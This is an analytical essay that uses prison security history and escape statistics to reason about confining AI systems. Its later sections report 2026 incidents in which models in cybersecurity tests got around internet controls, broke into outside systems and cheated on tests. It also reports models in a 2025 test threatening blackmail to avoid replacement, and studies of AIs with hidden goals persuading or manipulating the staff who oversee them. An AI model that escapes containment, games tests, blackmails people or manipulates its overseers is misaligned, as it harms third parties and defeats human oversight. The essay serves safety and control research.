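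Other high-security prisons in England changed too. MacLean and colleagues describe teams whose members only do searches, partly so that prisoners can't condition them. These teams search the cells of the highest-security prisoners every month, and watch wing officers search to check whether their standards have slipped. Prisons also limited how much property prisoners could keep in their cells. The support for these measures comes from the opinions of inquiries, but officers probably do search more thoroughly when they don't have to face the prisoner's anger for the rest of the week.

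After the escape, the Prison Service also sent an official to the Maze to see what it could learn. He recalls in the Counter Extremism Project's *Rapid Review Managing Threat of Violent Extremism in Prisons* (2025) that although he had grown up in Northern Ireland, he was unprepared for how hard the prison was to manage.

Thirty years later, Whitemoor seems strict in some ways and lax in others. Inspectors who visited in October 2025 criticised its "inflexible" rule on how many staff must be present before officers unlock prisoners. The officers' union, the POA, rejected that criticism. The inspectors also found that staff weren't motivated to enforce cleanliness and that wing leaders didn't inspect regularly. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Whitemoor* (2026) says staff used force less often than the average for similar prisons, but used PAVA, an incapacitant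 spray, almost as often as the other four combined. The lapses in cleanliness show that a rigid rule about unlocking doesn't make staff careful about everything else, though they don't show that prisoners are in control.

### Ashworth after the brutality inquiry

Ashworth, near Liverpool, is one of England's three high-security psychiatric hospitals. In 1991 a television documentary alleged that its staff ill-treated patients. Sir Louis Blom-Cooper led an inquiry, which found appalling abuses and in August 1992 made 90 recommendations. Among them were better handling of complaints, independent advocates for patients, easier visiting and more access to telephones.

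A task force set out to change the hospital's culture. It considered the preoccupation with security "all pervasive" and often unnecessary. It wanted patients to receive their post unopened unless the staff treating them decided otherwise, and it wanted to move decisions down to these ward teams. In April 1994 the hospital put its patients with personality disorders, many of them serious offenders, into a separate unit, which got the same freedoms as the rest of the hospital. Fallon, Bluglass and colleagues (1999), in *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into the Personality Disorder Unit*, did not object to a more liberal regime for many mentally ill patients, who had been Blom-Cooper's main concern, but they thought extending it to everyone was a serious mistake.

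Part of the problem was that patients could use a freedom given to one group to argue for their own. When patients on one ward for the mentally ill could carry cash, patients with personality disorders could ask why men with psychosis could handle money and they couldn't. It was hard to give an answer that sounded fair.

On Lawrence Ward, in the personality disorder unit, patients ran their own businesses and pornography was widely available. A former patient brought his young daughter to visit. Staff let her spend time, often unsupervised, with men with appalling criminal records, and one of them visited her at home during escorted leave. Fallon and colleagues concluded that she was being groomed for sexual abuse. The clinical staff did nothing to stop the visits, and some thought they were good for the patient.

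The hospital did sometimes try to regain control. Fallon and colleagues' timetable shows what happened when managers banned patients from having cash cards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1993 | The Lawrence Ward team lets several patients manage their own money |
| 6 March 1995 | The security department tells wards that patients may not handle cash or credit cards |
| 23 March 1995 | The general manager bans patients from commercial activities |
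| July 1995 | Senior managers reaffirm the ban on cards |
| August 1995 | The ward manager sends the general manager a draft policy on cards |
| October 1995 | A consultant writes to the general manager with the patients' views |
| 2 April 1996 | Another manager writes that the answer is "definitely no" |
| 30 May 1996 | The unit's new clinical manager goes to the ward and insists that staff destroy the cards |
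| June 1996 | The shop on the ward closes |

The ban took almost 15 months to reach the ward. The timetable doesn't show anyone openly refusing to obey it. While people wrote drafts and letters about it, the patients kept their cards. The clinical manager got the cards destroyed by going to the ward in person, which suggests that someone could have had them destroyed much earlier.

The wider problems came out because of a patient, Steven Daggett, who absconded during an escorted trip in September 1996. A search just afterwards found hard-core videos in a room that the shop had used. After Daggett returned, he told managers about the child, the pornography and the money, and wrote a dossier called *My Concerns*. But the hospital didn't search the whole ward until 17 January 1997, and by then staff had told patients to hand in illicit tapes, so the patients knew what to expect. Searchers found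 about 1,200 videotapes, most of them not pornographic. One patient had wiped his computer, and the last time recorded on its disk was 12.34 that morning. A police inspector was convinced that somebody had warned the patients.

Outsiders had visited Ashworth throughout these years. The authority in charge of the three hospitals set quality standards and sent teams to check wards, but its contracts did not mention searching until near the end of the authority's existence, so its reviews did not cover security. It found that 83% of team meetings in a sample of wards had minutes, but none of its reviews identified Lawrence Ward as a problem. Its chairman, Anne-Marie Nelson, told the inquiry that it was very difficult to learn what was happening on a ward if nobody there was prepared to be open.

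Fallon and colleagues found that Ashworth Hospital had suppressed four critical internal reports and twice misled ministers. They described its senior managers as secretive, out of touch and unable to control the institution. They had no confidence that the hospital could flourish under any management and recommended closing it.

The government kept it open. Sir Richard Tilt, a former head of the Prison Service, reviewed security at all three hospitals, and in 2000 his recommendations led to stronger perimeters and stricter rules on searches, possessions and phone calls. Some forensic psychiatrists objected that this relied too much on fences and searches and too little on staff who know their patients. They had a point, since a good nurse may notice things that physical security misses. Fallon and colleagues had also valued such knowledge, but argued that it works only within clear rules,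 some of which no ward team should be able to change.

### Was it really a swing from harsh to lax?

Fallon and colleagues describe Ashworth's history partly as a swing between harshness and leniency. In this account, staff were brutal, an inquiry made the hospital kinder, patients took advantage, and another inquiry made it strict again. The sequence of inquiries fits this account.

But the hospital's security was already lax while its regime was still harsh. Joy Kinsley, a former prison governor, audited its security in July 1992, a month before Blom-Cooper's findings came out. She found no adequate policy on searching. One ward manager claimed that a single shift did 90% of the security checks. Staff on Lawrence Ward already thought searching less important because of the kind of patients they had. The task force complained a few months later of too much security. Fallon and colleagues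 remarked that readers might think the two accounts described different hospitals.

Both accounts could be true. A nurse can humiliate patients every day without ever searching under their mattresses. Harshness is easy to mistake for security because both are unpleasant for the people locked up. When a scandal forces the institution to become kinder, managers may drop unpleasant practices that kept the unit secure along with those that were only harsh. Staff whom an inquiry has just condemned for cruelty are also in a weak position to insist on a search.

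Kinsley's remedy was to give staff short instructions instead of what she called "thick policies". A nurse has no time to read a long policy and work out what it requires, and her managers will find it hard to discipline her for not following it. If she is told to search two named rooms before noon, she knows what to do and anyone can check whether she did it. Such instructions needn't conflict with patients' rights, since the hospital could have investigated every complaint of brutality and still had staff search every room. Kinsley's advice is professional opinion, and Ashworth never tested it properly, because ward teams there could treat the security department as only advisory.

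### What an outside inspector could check

Tumim at Whitemoor and several sets of visitors at Ashworth failed to raise the alarm, so a conditioned unit can evidently look acceptable to experienced people. Its staff may be relaxed and its prisoners content. An inspector needs checks that don't depend on what its staff and prisoners report. The checks below follow from what went wrong in these three places. Nobody seems to have tested whether these checks would distinguish a conditioned unit from a sound one.

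The simplest check is to repeat a routine task. An inspector who arrives unannounced can ask for the number of prisoners and then count them herself, face by face. At the Maze the total would probably have been right, since McCamley couldn't remember an assumed count ever being wrong. But she would have learned a lot from the officers' reaction, because they needed the prisoners' permission to walk down the wing.

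She can also walk the unit with an ordinary officer, preferably one she has picked herself, and ask him to show her every room. If he hesitates at a door, she should ask when he last went in. Covered windows and furniture in odd places, like the refrigerator in Whitemoor's gym, are easy to spot. She should find out who agreed to each one and when, because a recent, unexplained exception is more worrying than an old one with a signed explanation.

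She can test the search records by choosing a cell at random and timing a full search of the property in it. If it takes three hours and the records show that two officers searched eight such cells in a morning, the records are wrong. Someone could then be hiding things in the cells, though the test wouldn't prove it.

The inspector should pay particular attention to prisoners in trusted jobs. He or she should compare the number of these jobs with the number a year or two earlier, and ask who chose the prisoners and whether security staff had a say. Kinsley pointed out that the Ashworth patients whom staff trusted to move around the grounds were often the ones who tried to escape, and that staff seldom searched them because of this trust. At the Maze, the inspector could have followed McFarlane for an afternoon and written down every gate that officers opened for him.

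She can test managers by listing every restriction they have imposed on the unit in the past two years and checking when each took effect. Some delay is normal, but a ban that has produced several letters and no confiscated cards after six months is a bad sign. So is a safeguard that managers suspended and did not restore for many months, like the searches at Whitemoor. She should also look at the original rule, not just last year's figures, for the same reason as the manager whose officers did 5% fewer searches each month.

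An inspector can check a unit's cell searches by comparing them with searches by a team from another prison. Suppose the unit's own officers find one forbidden item in every 100 searches, and the outside team finds one in every ten. Either the outside team searched more suspicious cells, or the unit's officers are missing most of what is there. The inspector can largely rule out the first explanation if she chooses the cells at random and nobody on the unit knows the date in advance.

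Written reports are harder to check, because an inspector can't ask for one that she doesn't know about, but she can ask the people who write them. At Ashworth, the security managers' minutes had recorded dangerous practices for years. If an inspector had spoken privately to everyone who wrote internal reports, and compared their originals with what managers had circulated, she might have found that a 19-page report on a hostage-taking had reached the staff as nine pages.

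Lastly, she should ask several officers separately about the last time they refused a prisoner something. In a sound unit, most will remember a recent refusal, and it will usually have stood. If they can't think of one, prisoners may have stopped asking because they already have what they want. If a manager reversed the refusal the next day, she should ask him why, and whether he told the officer before he told the prisoner.

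## How many breaches can be tolerated

Even a well-run unit will fail some checks, so the inspector has to decide how much failure is acceptable. No prison can promise that nobody will escape. How much risk it can accept depends on what an escaped prisoner could do and whether anyone would catch him.

### How often prisoners get away

In England and Wales, a prisoner counts as having escaped if he breaks out of a closed prison or gets away from an escort, such as staff taking him to court. The Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* figures leave out anyone who is free for less than 15 minutes and commits no offence in that time. A prisoner who walks out of an open prison without having to get past a physical barrier counts as having absconded, not escaped.

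The table combines HMPPS (2026) counts for the year to March 2026 with the prison population of 87,342 from *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026).

| How the prisoner got away | Number | Per 10,000 prisoners | Still free after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped from a closed prison | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escaped from an escort | 14 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Absconded from an open prison | 78 | 8.9 | 30 |
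| Failed to return from temporary release | 51 | 5.8 | 12 |

No more than four prisoners have broken out of closed prisons in any year since 2004/05. Open prisons lose a larger share of their prisoners than the table suggests, because most prisoners aren't held in one. Among open-prison inmates whose main offence was theft, there were 112 absconds for every 1,000 prisoners.

Category A prisoners, whose escape would be the most dangerous, have escaped only twice in 29 years, most recently in 2012/13. If prisons held about 1,000 of them throughout, which is a rough assumption, that is 0.7 escapes per 10,000 prisoner-years. (A prisoner-year is one prisoner held for one year.)

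The United States has no comparable count. According to KGUN 9, the federal figures can include people who were already outside and failed to report back, and some states don't separate these cases from breakouts. Bryce Peterson, who studies escapes, told WGCU News (2023) that his team had found 600 escapes in one year. He was confident the real number was over 1,000, with at least half from local jails. Marc Bullaro, a former assistant deputy warden quoted by KGUN 9, guessed about 2,000.

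If half of these escapes were from state and federal prisons, the yearly rate was between 4 and 8 per 10,000 prisoners, based on the 1,254,224 people those prisons held at the end of 2023, according to Governing. Most of the escapees probably just walked away. WABE's *Hundreds Of Georgia Inmates Escape* reports 717 escapes since 2009 from Georgia's transitional centres, where prisoners prepare for release, and 84 from its state prisons. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023) reports a similar finding from 2006 and 2007, when most people sentenced for a federal escape had left a non-secure facility or failed to return to custody. The American rate for secure prisons must therefore be well below that range, but nobody seems to have published a reliable figure.

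### How many are caught, and how many had help

Police catch most escapees quickly. *Catch 'em if you can* (Peterson, 2024) examined 610 people who escaped from American prisons and jails. Police recaptured more than 91% within a year, and very few stayed free for more than a few days. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow* reports over 92% for 611 people who escaped in 2009, but this is almost certainly the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

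People who walked away from non-secure facilities were less likely to be caught and stayed free longer than those who broke out of secure ones, perhaps because police search less hard for walkaways. Peterson found his cases through public sources, which probably missed many walkaways, so the recapture rate for all American escapes may be lower than 91%.

The pattern is similar in England and Wales. There were 35 escapes in the latest year and the two before it (HMPPS, 2025), and 29 of those prisoners (83%) were back in custody within 30 days. Only 62% of the prisoners who absconded in the latest year were back in custody within that time.

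No one appears to have counted how many escapes staff assisted. After Vicky White drove Casey White out of the Alabama jail, the criminologist Jeff Mellow called such help "super rare", according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance (2022). He is probably right about escapes as a whole, but most of these are walkaways, which need no help. If 950 of 1,000 escapes were walkaways and staff assisted ten of the other 50, they would have assisted 1% of all escapes but 20% of those from secure custody. A manager guarding a dangerous prisoner needs the second percentage, and the published figures don't provide it.

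### Why prisons don't aim for zero

A prisoner on the run needs food, money and somewhere to sleep, while the police have his photograph and a list of his relatives. He can do terrible things, but only in one place at a time. In his dissertation, Peterson described most escapes as nonviolent and relatively minor, and recommended that prisons punish more of them internally instead of seeking new criminal charges. Even the exceptionally expensive Dannemora manhunt cost the state $23 million in overtime and ended in 23 days.

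Preventing the remaining escapes would also have drawbacks, as the history of temporary release in England and Wales shows. Temporary release lets prisoners leave for a short time, for example to work or see their families. Between 2013 and 2015 the government tightened the rules, and the number of releases fell by 40%, from 530,886 to 320,582 a year. A government study in 2018 found that prisoners who got more temporary release reoffended slightly less, and in 2019 the government encouraged prison governors to use it earlier and more often.

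In the latest year there were 404,005 temporary releases and 51 failures to return, or one in 7,900. Banning temporary release would prevent all 51. It would also keep thousands of prisoners from jobs and families, and if the 2018 study is right, some of them would later commit crimes they otherwise wouldn't have. That study found only an association, though, and governors presumably chose the prisoners they trusted most for release. Martin Horn, a professor of corrections, told WABE that Georgia's transitional centres were good programmes even though "we're never going to eliminate risks."

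In the same year, staff in England and Wales also released 192 prisoners by mistake, almost 14 times as many as escaped. The causes include miscalculated sentences and misplaced warrants. A prison service with a spare million pounds might protect the public better by hiring clerks than by strengthening its walls.

### Putting a number on the risk

A manager can compare these costs by working out the expected yearly loss from each prisoner:

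expected loss = escape rate × (share recaptured × loss if recaptured + share not recaptured × loss if not recaptured)

Suppose that an escape costs £50,000 if police recapture the prisoner and £1 million if they never do (both amounts are invented). With the 83% recapture share, the average escape costs about £213,000 (0.83 × £50,000 + 0.17 × £1 million, calculated with unrounded shares). At 1.6 escapes per 10,000 prisoners, the expected loss is £34 per prisoner per year, or about £3 million for the whole country. A security measure that prevented every escape but cost £100 per prisoner per year wouldn't be worth buying. The £34 is probably a little high, because some prisoners who were still free after 30 days will have been caught since.

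An average like this is a poor guide to one dangerous prisoner. Pacific Standard's *Can Prisons Predict Which Inmates Will Try to Escape?* describes research by Culp on American escapes from 1988 to 1998. Prisoners with longer sentences and more violent convictions were more likely to try to escape, so those who could do the most harm may also have the highest escape rate.

The same formula gives the highest escape rate a manager can tolerate. Suppose she will accept an expected loss of £10,000 a year from one captive, and recapturing him would still cost £50,000.

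| Share recaptured | Loss if not recaptured | Highest tolerable escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | £1 million | 1 in 21 a year |
| 83% | £100 million | 1 in 1,700 a year |
| 10% | £100 million | 1 in 9,000 a year |
| None | £10 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

When a captive could do £100 million of damage, raising the share recaptured from 83% to 99% helps as much as cutting the escape rate to a sixteenth. A prison that can't afford better walls may therefore be able to pay for better pursuit instead. If recapture is impossible, the prison has to rely on preventing the escape.

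The formula isn't useful to someone who believes the loss from a breach would be unlimited. The tolerable rate of breaches is then zero, which no form of confinement can guarantee, so she has an argument against holding the captive at all.

### What a clean record can prove

A long period without escapes limits how high the risk could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny. If the true chance of escape were 3% a year, the chance of 100 years without one would be just under 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), so such a record makes a rate above 3% hard to believe. But if the true rate were 2%, the same record would still occur 13% of the time, which isn't unusual enough to rule that rate out.

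After n independent captive-years with no escapes, the 95% upper bound on the yearly escape rate is about 3/n. This bound is the rate at which the chance of no escapes, (1 − rate)ⁿ, equals 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

To support a rate of 1 in 21, a manager needs about 64 captive-years without an escape, which a wing of 64 similar prisoners could provide in one year. She needs 3 million to support a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and all the prisons in England and Wales together would have to go 34 years without an escape to reach that total.

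The years also have to be independent and alike. If they were, Clinton's roughly 150 clean years before the 2015 escape would be consistent with a rate of up to 2% a year. But the prison had dropped some of its checks by then, so the earlier years were weak evidence about the risk in 2015.

Independence is an even bigger problem with a confined AI. Running 1,000 copies of one model for a year does not provide 1,000 independent captive-years, because any weakness that one copy can exploit, the others can exploit too. When the developer replaces the model with a more capable one, the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

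The record must also be accurate. If guards notice only one breach in five, 100 years without a recorded breach are consistent with a breach rate of up to 15% a year, instead of 3%.

A fair objection to the 3/n bound is that it ignores everything except the record. An engineer who knows that a computer has no network connection can reasonably believe that the risk is far below 3%, just as a governor can take some comfort from a thick wall. Testers can also try to break out, and learn more in a week than from years of waiting. But such knowledge can be wrong. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested an isolated environment before running its models in it, and the models still got out through previously unknown flaws.

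### The AI escapes of 2026

A confined AI might belong in the last row of the table. If it copied itself onto computers that its developer didn't control, nobody could be sure of finding every copy, and a capable system could do far more damage than one escaped prisoner. With a single such system, ten years without a breach would still be consistent with a yearly breach rate of up to about 26%. That is far above one in a million, so the developer would have to rely almost entirely on other evidence.

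But some AI escapes are reversible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

Both companies recovered substantially. Hugging Face removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI began stopping the test runs, quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible, and paused some of its training. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any model copying itself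 to outside machines.

Data were harder to recover. The models had obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. A company can delete such a dataset but can't make people who have downloaded it delete their copies.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The 15-minute allowance used in prison statistics for a man on foot would be far too long for software.

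None of the Claude models tried to escape or copied itself to an outside system. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. This was more like releasing a prisoner by mistake than a breakout, although one model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. The newest of the three stopped on its own when it reached that conclusion.

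In several of these cases, recovery was slow because nobody had noticed the breach. A prisoner who escapes leaves an empty bed, which an honest count will reveal within hours. An AI that breaks into another company's computers is still running on its own company's computers, so a count would find nothing missing. Anthropic did not find its earliest incidents, from April, until July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

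In late May, a team at OpenAI saw a model using the internet without permission, but the people in charge of security didn't understand what was happening until an alert on 19 July. By October the company had disclosed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and the company didn't find out until September. OpenAI also took months to learn that one of its agents had hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026).

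Regulators may not be satisfied that the companies cleaned up afterwards. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. In early December, the Commission was still assessing their answers to its questions.

These incidents weaken the argument that an AI's escape rate must be one in a million. Suppose that developers can reverse 99% of breaches at a cost of £1 million each, and that the other 1% cause £10 billion of damage each. The average breach then costs about £101 million, so a manager who accepts an expected loss of £10,000 a year can tolerate a yearly rate of about 1 in 10,000. That limit is a hundred times more lenient than one in a million, but 99% of the expected loss still comes from the breaches that developers cannot reverse.

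The 1% is also a guess. Suppose the developers could shut down every copy involved in OpenAI's 19 incidents and Anthropic's three. By the same reasoning as for clean years, 22 reversible breaches are still consistent with an irreversible share of up to about 13%, which would lower the tolerable rate to 1 in 130,000. Even that rate assumes that the incidents were independent and that future models will be no better at avoiding shutdown.

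Developers can improve their chances by noticing breaches sooner. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, so the monitoring may do worse on a new one.

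## Applying prison practice to people who question a confined AI

As far as OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, none of the models in the breaches of 2026 had to persuade an employee to let it out. But if developers secure their systems better, persuading staff may become the easiest way for a model to get out, just as prison officers can become the easiest smuggling route when others close.

### Who stands in the guard's place

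A prison officer both talks to the prisoner and holds the keys. At an AI company, different people often do these two jobs.

A researcher who questions the AI all day has the job most like that of a prison officer on a wing. The AI might talk her into describing how the company monitors it, running a program it has written, or trusting an answer she should have checked.

An evaluator tests whether the system is dangerous and reports the findings. The system might persuade the evaluator that an alarming result came only from a fault in the test. This is hard to guard against because tests often have faults.

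An engineer with access can do the most damage in one step, by connecting a network, widening a permission or copying the model's weights. The request for that step need not look suspicious, just as turning off some water didn't in New Orleans. When an AI asks for one more folder to finish a task, it usually does need it.

A manager who approves wider use of the AI may never talk to it. He relies on summaries from his staff, and the AI may have helped write some of them. He also has a commercial reason to approve, so he may ask few questions if the AI seems to be working well.

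An AI could gain leverage over anyone who questions it. In a test Anthropic published in 2025, several leading models were placed in a fictional company and threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. A researcher who secretly breaks a rule for an AI gives it similar leverage, if it can remember the conversation and contact someone else.

### The AI-box games and Blake Lemoine

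In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a game with people who were sure they could keep an AI confined. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release the AI. Yudkowsky won both of his games that year and one of three later games with larger stakes.

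Three wins in five games are consistent with any true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The players also kept their conversations secret, so that nobody could read one winning argument and say they would have resisted it. But without a transcript, an outsider can't tell whether the gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real engineer or let the AI out because they wanted people to take the danger seriously.

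In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, Datawitch describes being certain of winning, then losing to a housemate after about four hours. Datawitch defended keeping the conversation secret because it included things too personal to post, and thought the game would have gone differently without privacy. If so, the game had something in common with grooming, which also depends on private disclosures.

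A reader who had won as gatekeeper wondered whether most people who win don't report it. Another argued that prisoners and staff play this game a million times a day, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Prisoners do nearly always fail to escape from closed prisons, but most never try, and many of those who manipulate an officer want to get a phone rather than to escape.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language when he came to believe that it was a person with feelings. After his managers rejected this claim, he published conversations with it and arranged for a lawyer to speak to it. In 2022, Google put him on leave and then dismissed him, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules.

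Lemoine understood the technology and still acted on LaMDA's behalf against his employer's rules, which is a security problem whether or not LaMDA had feelings. He most resembles the rescuers in the Texas personnel files. They were rare there, but rescue may be a more common motive with an AI, which can't be anybody's lover in the ordinary sense. Lemoine is only one case, and he acted openly; an employee who copied the weights in secret would be much more dangerous.

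### What persuasion experiments have measured

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a guard's situation. Each of 120 people recruited online had four conversations with an AI about a decision. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal. For example, one AI was supposed to help build a website but also tried to get access to the participant's whole home folder.

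Participants made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some would have picked the worse investment or the weaker job candidate anyway, so persuasion can't explain the whole figure. The rate was 30.4% among participants who also had a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments on its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, told the model to push one side of a question about public policy, money or health. The comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided, which helps separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of biased information. Participants then chose whether to act on their views, including with money.

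The model changed beliefs and behaviour, although the results differed by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A company that searches its logs for flattery and threats may therefore miss the conversations that changed someone's mind.

AI can also be more persuasive than a person, at least under some conditions. In an August 2025 experiment, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate arguing for immigration. The chatbots moved opinion by 0.203 scale points and the video by 0.135. But the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't respond to viewers, so a person who could respond would be a better comparison.

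None of these participants was guarding anything, and few had a reason to be suspicious. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study of professionals who were checking an AI's work. The 72 consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics, and when they kept pressing, it apologised and flattered them without changing its conclusion.

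Walsh's account covers what GPT-4 wrote but not how many consultants gave in, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The account still shows a weakness in asking an AI to check its own answer. An evaluator who doubts a result should check it outside the conversation, just as the Alabama jail should have called the courthouse.

### Attachment over weeks of use

One conversation is a poor test of grooming, which takes months. A few experiments have followed people for about four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to the versions.

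The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment on every measure, with the strongest effect at moderate settings. Distress at being separated from the AI rose by 1.92 percentage points a week across all versions, or nearly eight points in four weeks, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking ones. So a businesslike manner may reduce, but not prevent, attachment among staff who use a system daily. However, an eight-point rise on a questionnaire does not show that staff would break a security rule for the AI.

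*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who already trusted the chatbot and found it socially attractive became more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that such systems also make people want to look after them, unlike most other objects of attachment. If so, this could help explain someone like Lemoine.

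Users attached to an AI model have already put pressure on the company that runs it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm, with GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o organised the protests. But a manager who has to switch off a dangerous system may face angry customers, and perhaps colleagues who agree with them.

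### One language model guarding another

Companies can also let an AI decide whether to grant another AI's request. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, tested something similar by having language models play a guard and a prisoner. The prisoner had nine messages to persuade the guard to allow either an extra hour in the yard or an escape. Two of the five models kept mixing up the roles, so the researchers analysed the other three.

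| Model | Prisoner got yard time | Prisoner escaped | Prisoner never tried to argue for escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5.0% | 68.1% |
| Orca2 | 23.0% | 6.5% | 47.9% |

The guards look much better at preventing escapes than at refusing small favours, partly because most prisoners never asked to escape. Among the Llama3 prisoners who tried, about 37% succeeded (3.4 ÷ 9.1), though this figure is very rough because it comes from at most 18 conversations. The share was about 16% for Command-r and about 12% for Orca2. A low escape rate is therefore weak evidence that a guard is hard to persuade, both in this experiment and in prisons.

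The researchers later added GPT-4.1. According to *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an account from FBK, the Italian research institute where several of them work, an abusive guard cut the prisoner's chances by 91%, while a respectful one was easier to persuade. This is weak evidence for using harsh guards, because the conversations were too short for grooming and a language model playing a guard doesn't have to live with the prisoner's resentment for years. All these models are also far behind current ones.

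### The prison practices one by one

The table gives the nearest equivalent of each prison practice. The last column covers only what companies have made public, and they may do more in private.

| Practice | Nearest equivalent | What carries over | What doesn't | Does any company do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choosing who may question the system or change its access | Past breaches are probably a better guide than background | Traits linked to affairs with prisoners may not matter | None has announced screening for this |
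| Training | Teaching staff how AIs persuade and to report small lapses | Early reporting removes leverage | A new model may use unfamiliar tactics | None has announced such a course |
| Rotation | Moving researchers between systems | A newcomer may question an odd exception | She may use the same model for all her work | None has announced it |
| Two-person rule | Two people must approve new access | Persuading one person isn't enough | One AI can talk to both | Anthropic, for access to weights |
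| Searches | Checking what leaves the system and what staff bring out of it | Nobody has to know who is compromised | Data can leave in seconds | Anthropic limits how fast data can leave |
| Communication limits | Isolated tests and a short list of people who may talk to the system | Fewer people to persuade | A company earns money by letting many people talk to its AI | Several isolate some tests, with failures in 2026 |
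| Outside inspection | Evaluators who work inside the company | Outsiders may notice what staff have got used to | They may talk to the AI too | Anthropic and OpenAI, since late 2026 |

Staff rotation probably loses more of its effect than other prison practices when applied to AI. A prison can move an officer to another wing, where she will rarely see the prisoner. An engineer who moves to another project may still use the same model at work and chat to a public version of it at home. But an AI often keeps no memory between conversations unless its developer provides one. If it does, clearing that memory regularly separates the two more thoroughly than moving the engineer, at least on the AI's side.

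Choosing who should question the AI is similarly difficult. Early trust in a chatbot may predict dependence on it, but an AI company could hardly exclude everyone who likes its product. A sceptic who wants to show that the tests are silly may be careless in other ways. Choosing people by how they have handled earlier access seems safer, though nobody has tested this.

Some measured evidence supports training. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about AI by playing the part of a language model being trained. Overall, this made an AI less successful at persuading them, and the estimated effect was in the same direction in all three situations tested, which included requests for a donation and for money. This is a better outcome measure than any of the prison courses had, but the tests were brief and the participants were not guarding access to anything.

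The second AI in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues is the closest thing to a measured two-person rule. Although weaker than the AI it was watching, it more than halved that AI's success. It also made people a little too cautious, cutting the success of honest AIs by 8.6 percentage points. In the website task, though, participants often responded by offering a single file instead of the whole folder, as a sensible engineer would.

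But the second AI could only advise, and the first AI never addressed it. In a real company, an AI might try to persuade its monitor too. The second approver should therefore be someone who sees the request and the reasons for it but hasn't been talking to the AI that made it. If two engineers have both spent the week working with that AI, their approvals are no more independent than those of the two officers at Buckley Hall would have been.

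Anthropic said in 2025 that two people must authorise access to its model weights, and that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are a very large file, so the speed limit could make stealing them slow enough to notice. Neither measure does much to stop an engineer from giving the AI an extra permission. To prevent that, a company would need to control permissions as carefully as it controls the weights. Both measures are supported by reasoning rather than by a count of thefts prevented.

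### The embedded evaluators

Companies used outside testers before late 2026. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The new arrangements put outsiders inside the company's offices.

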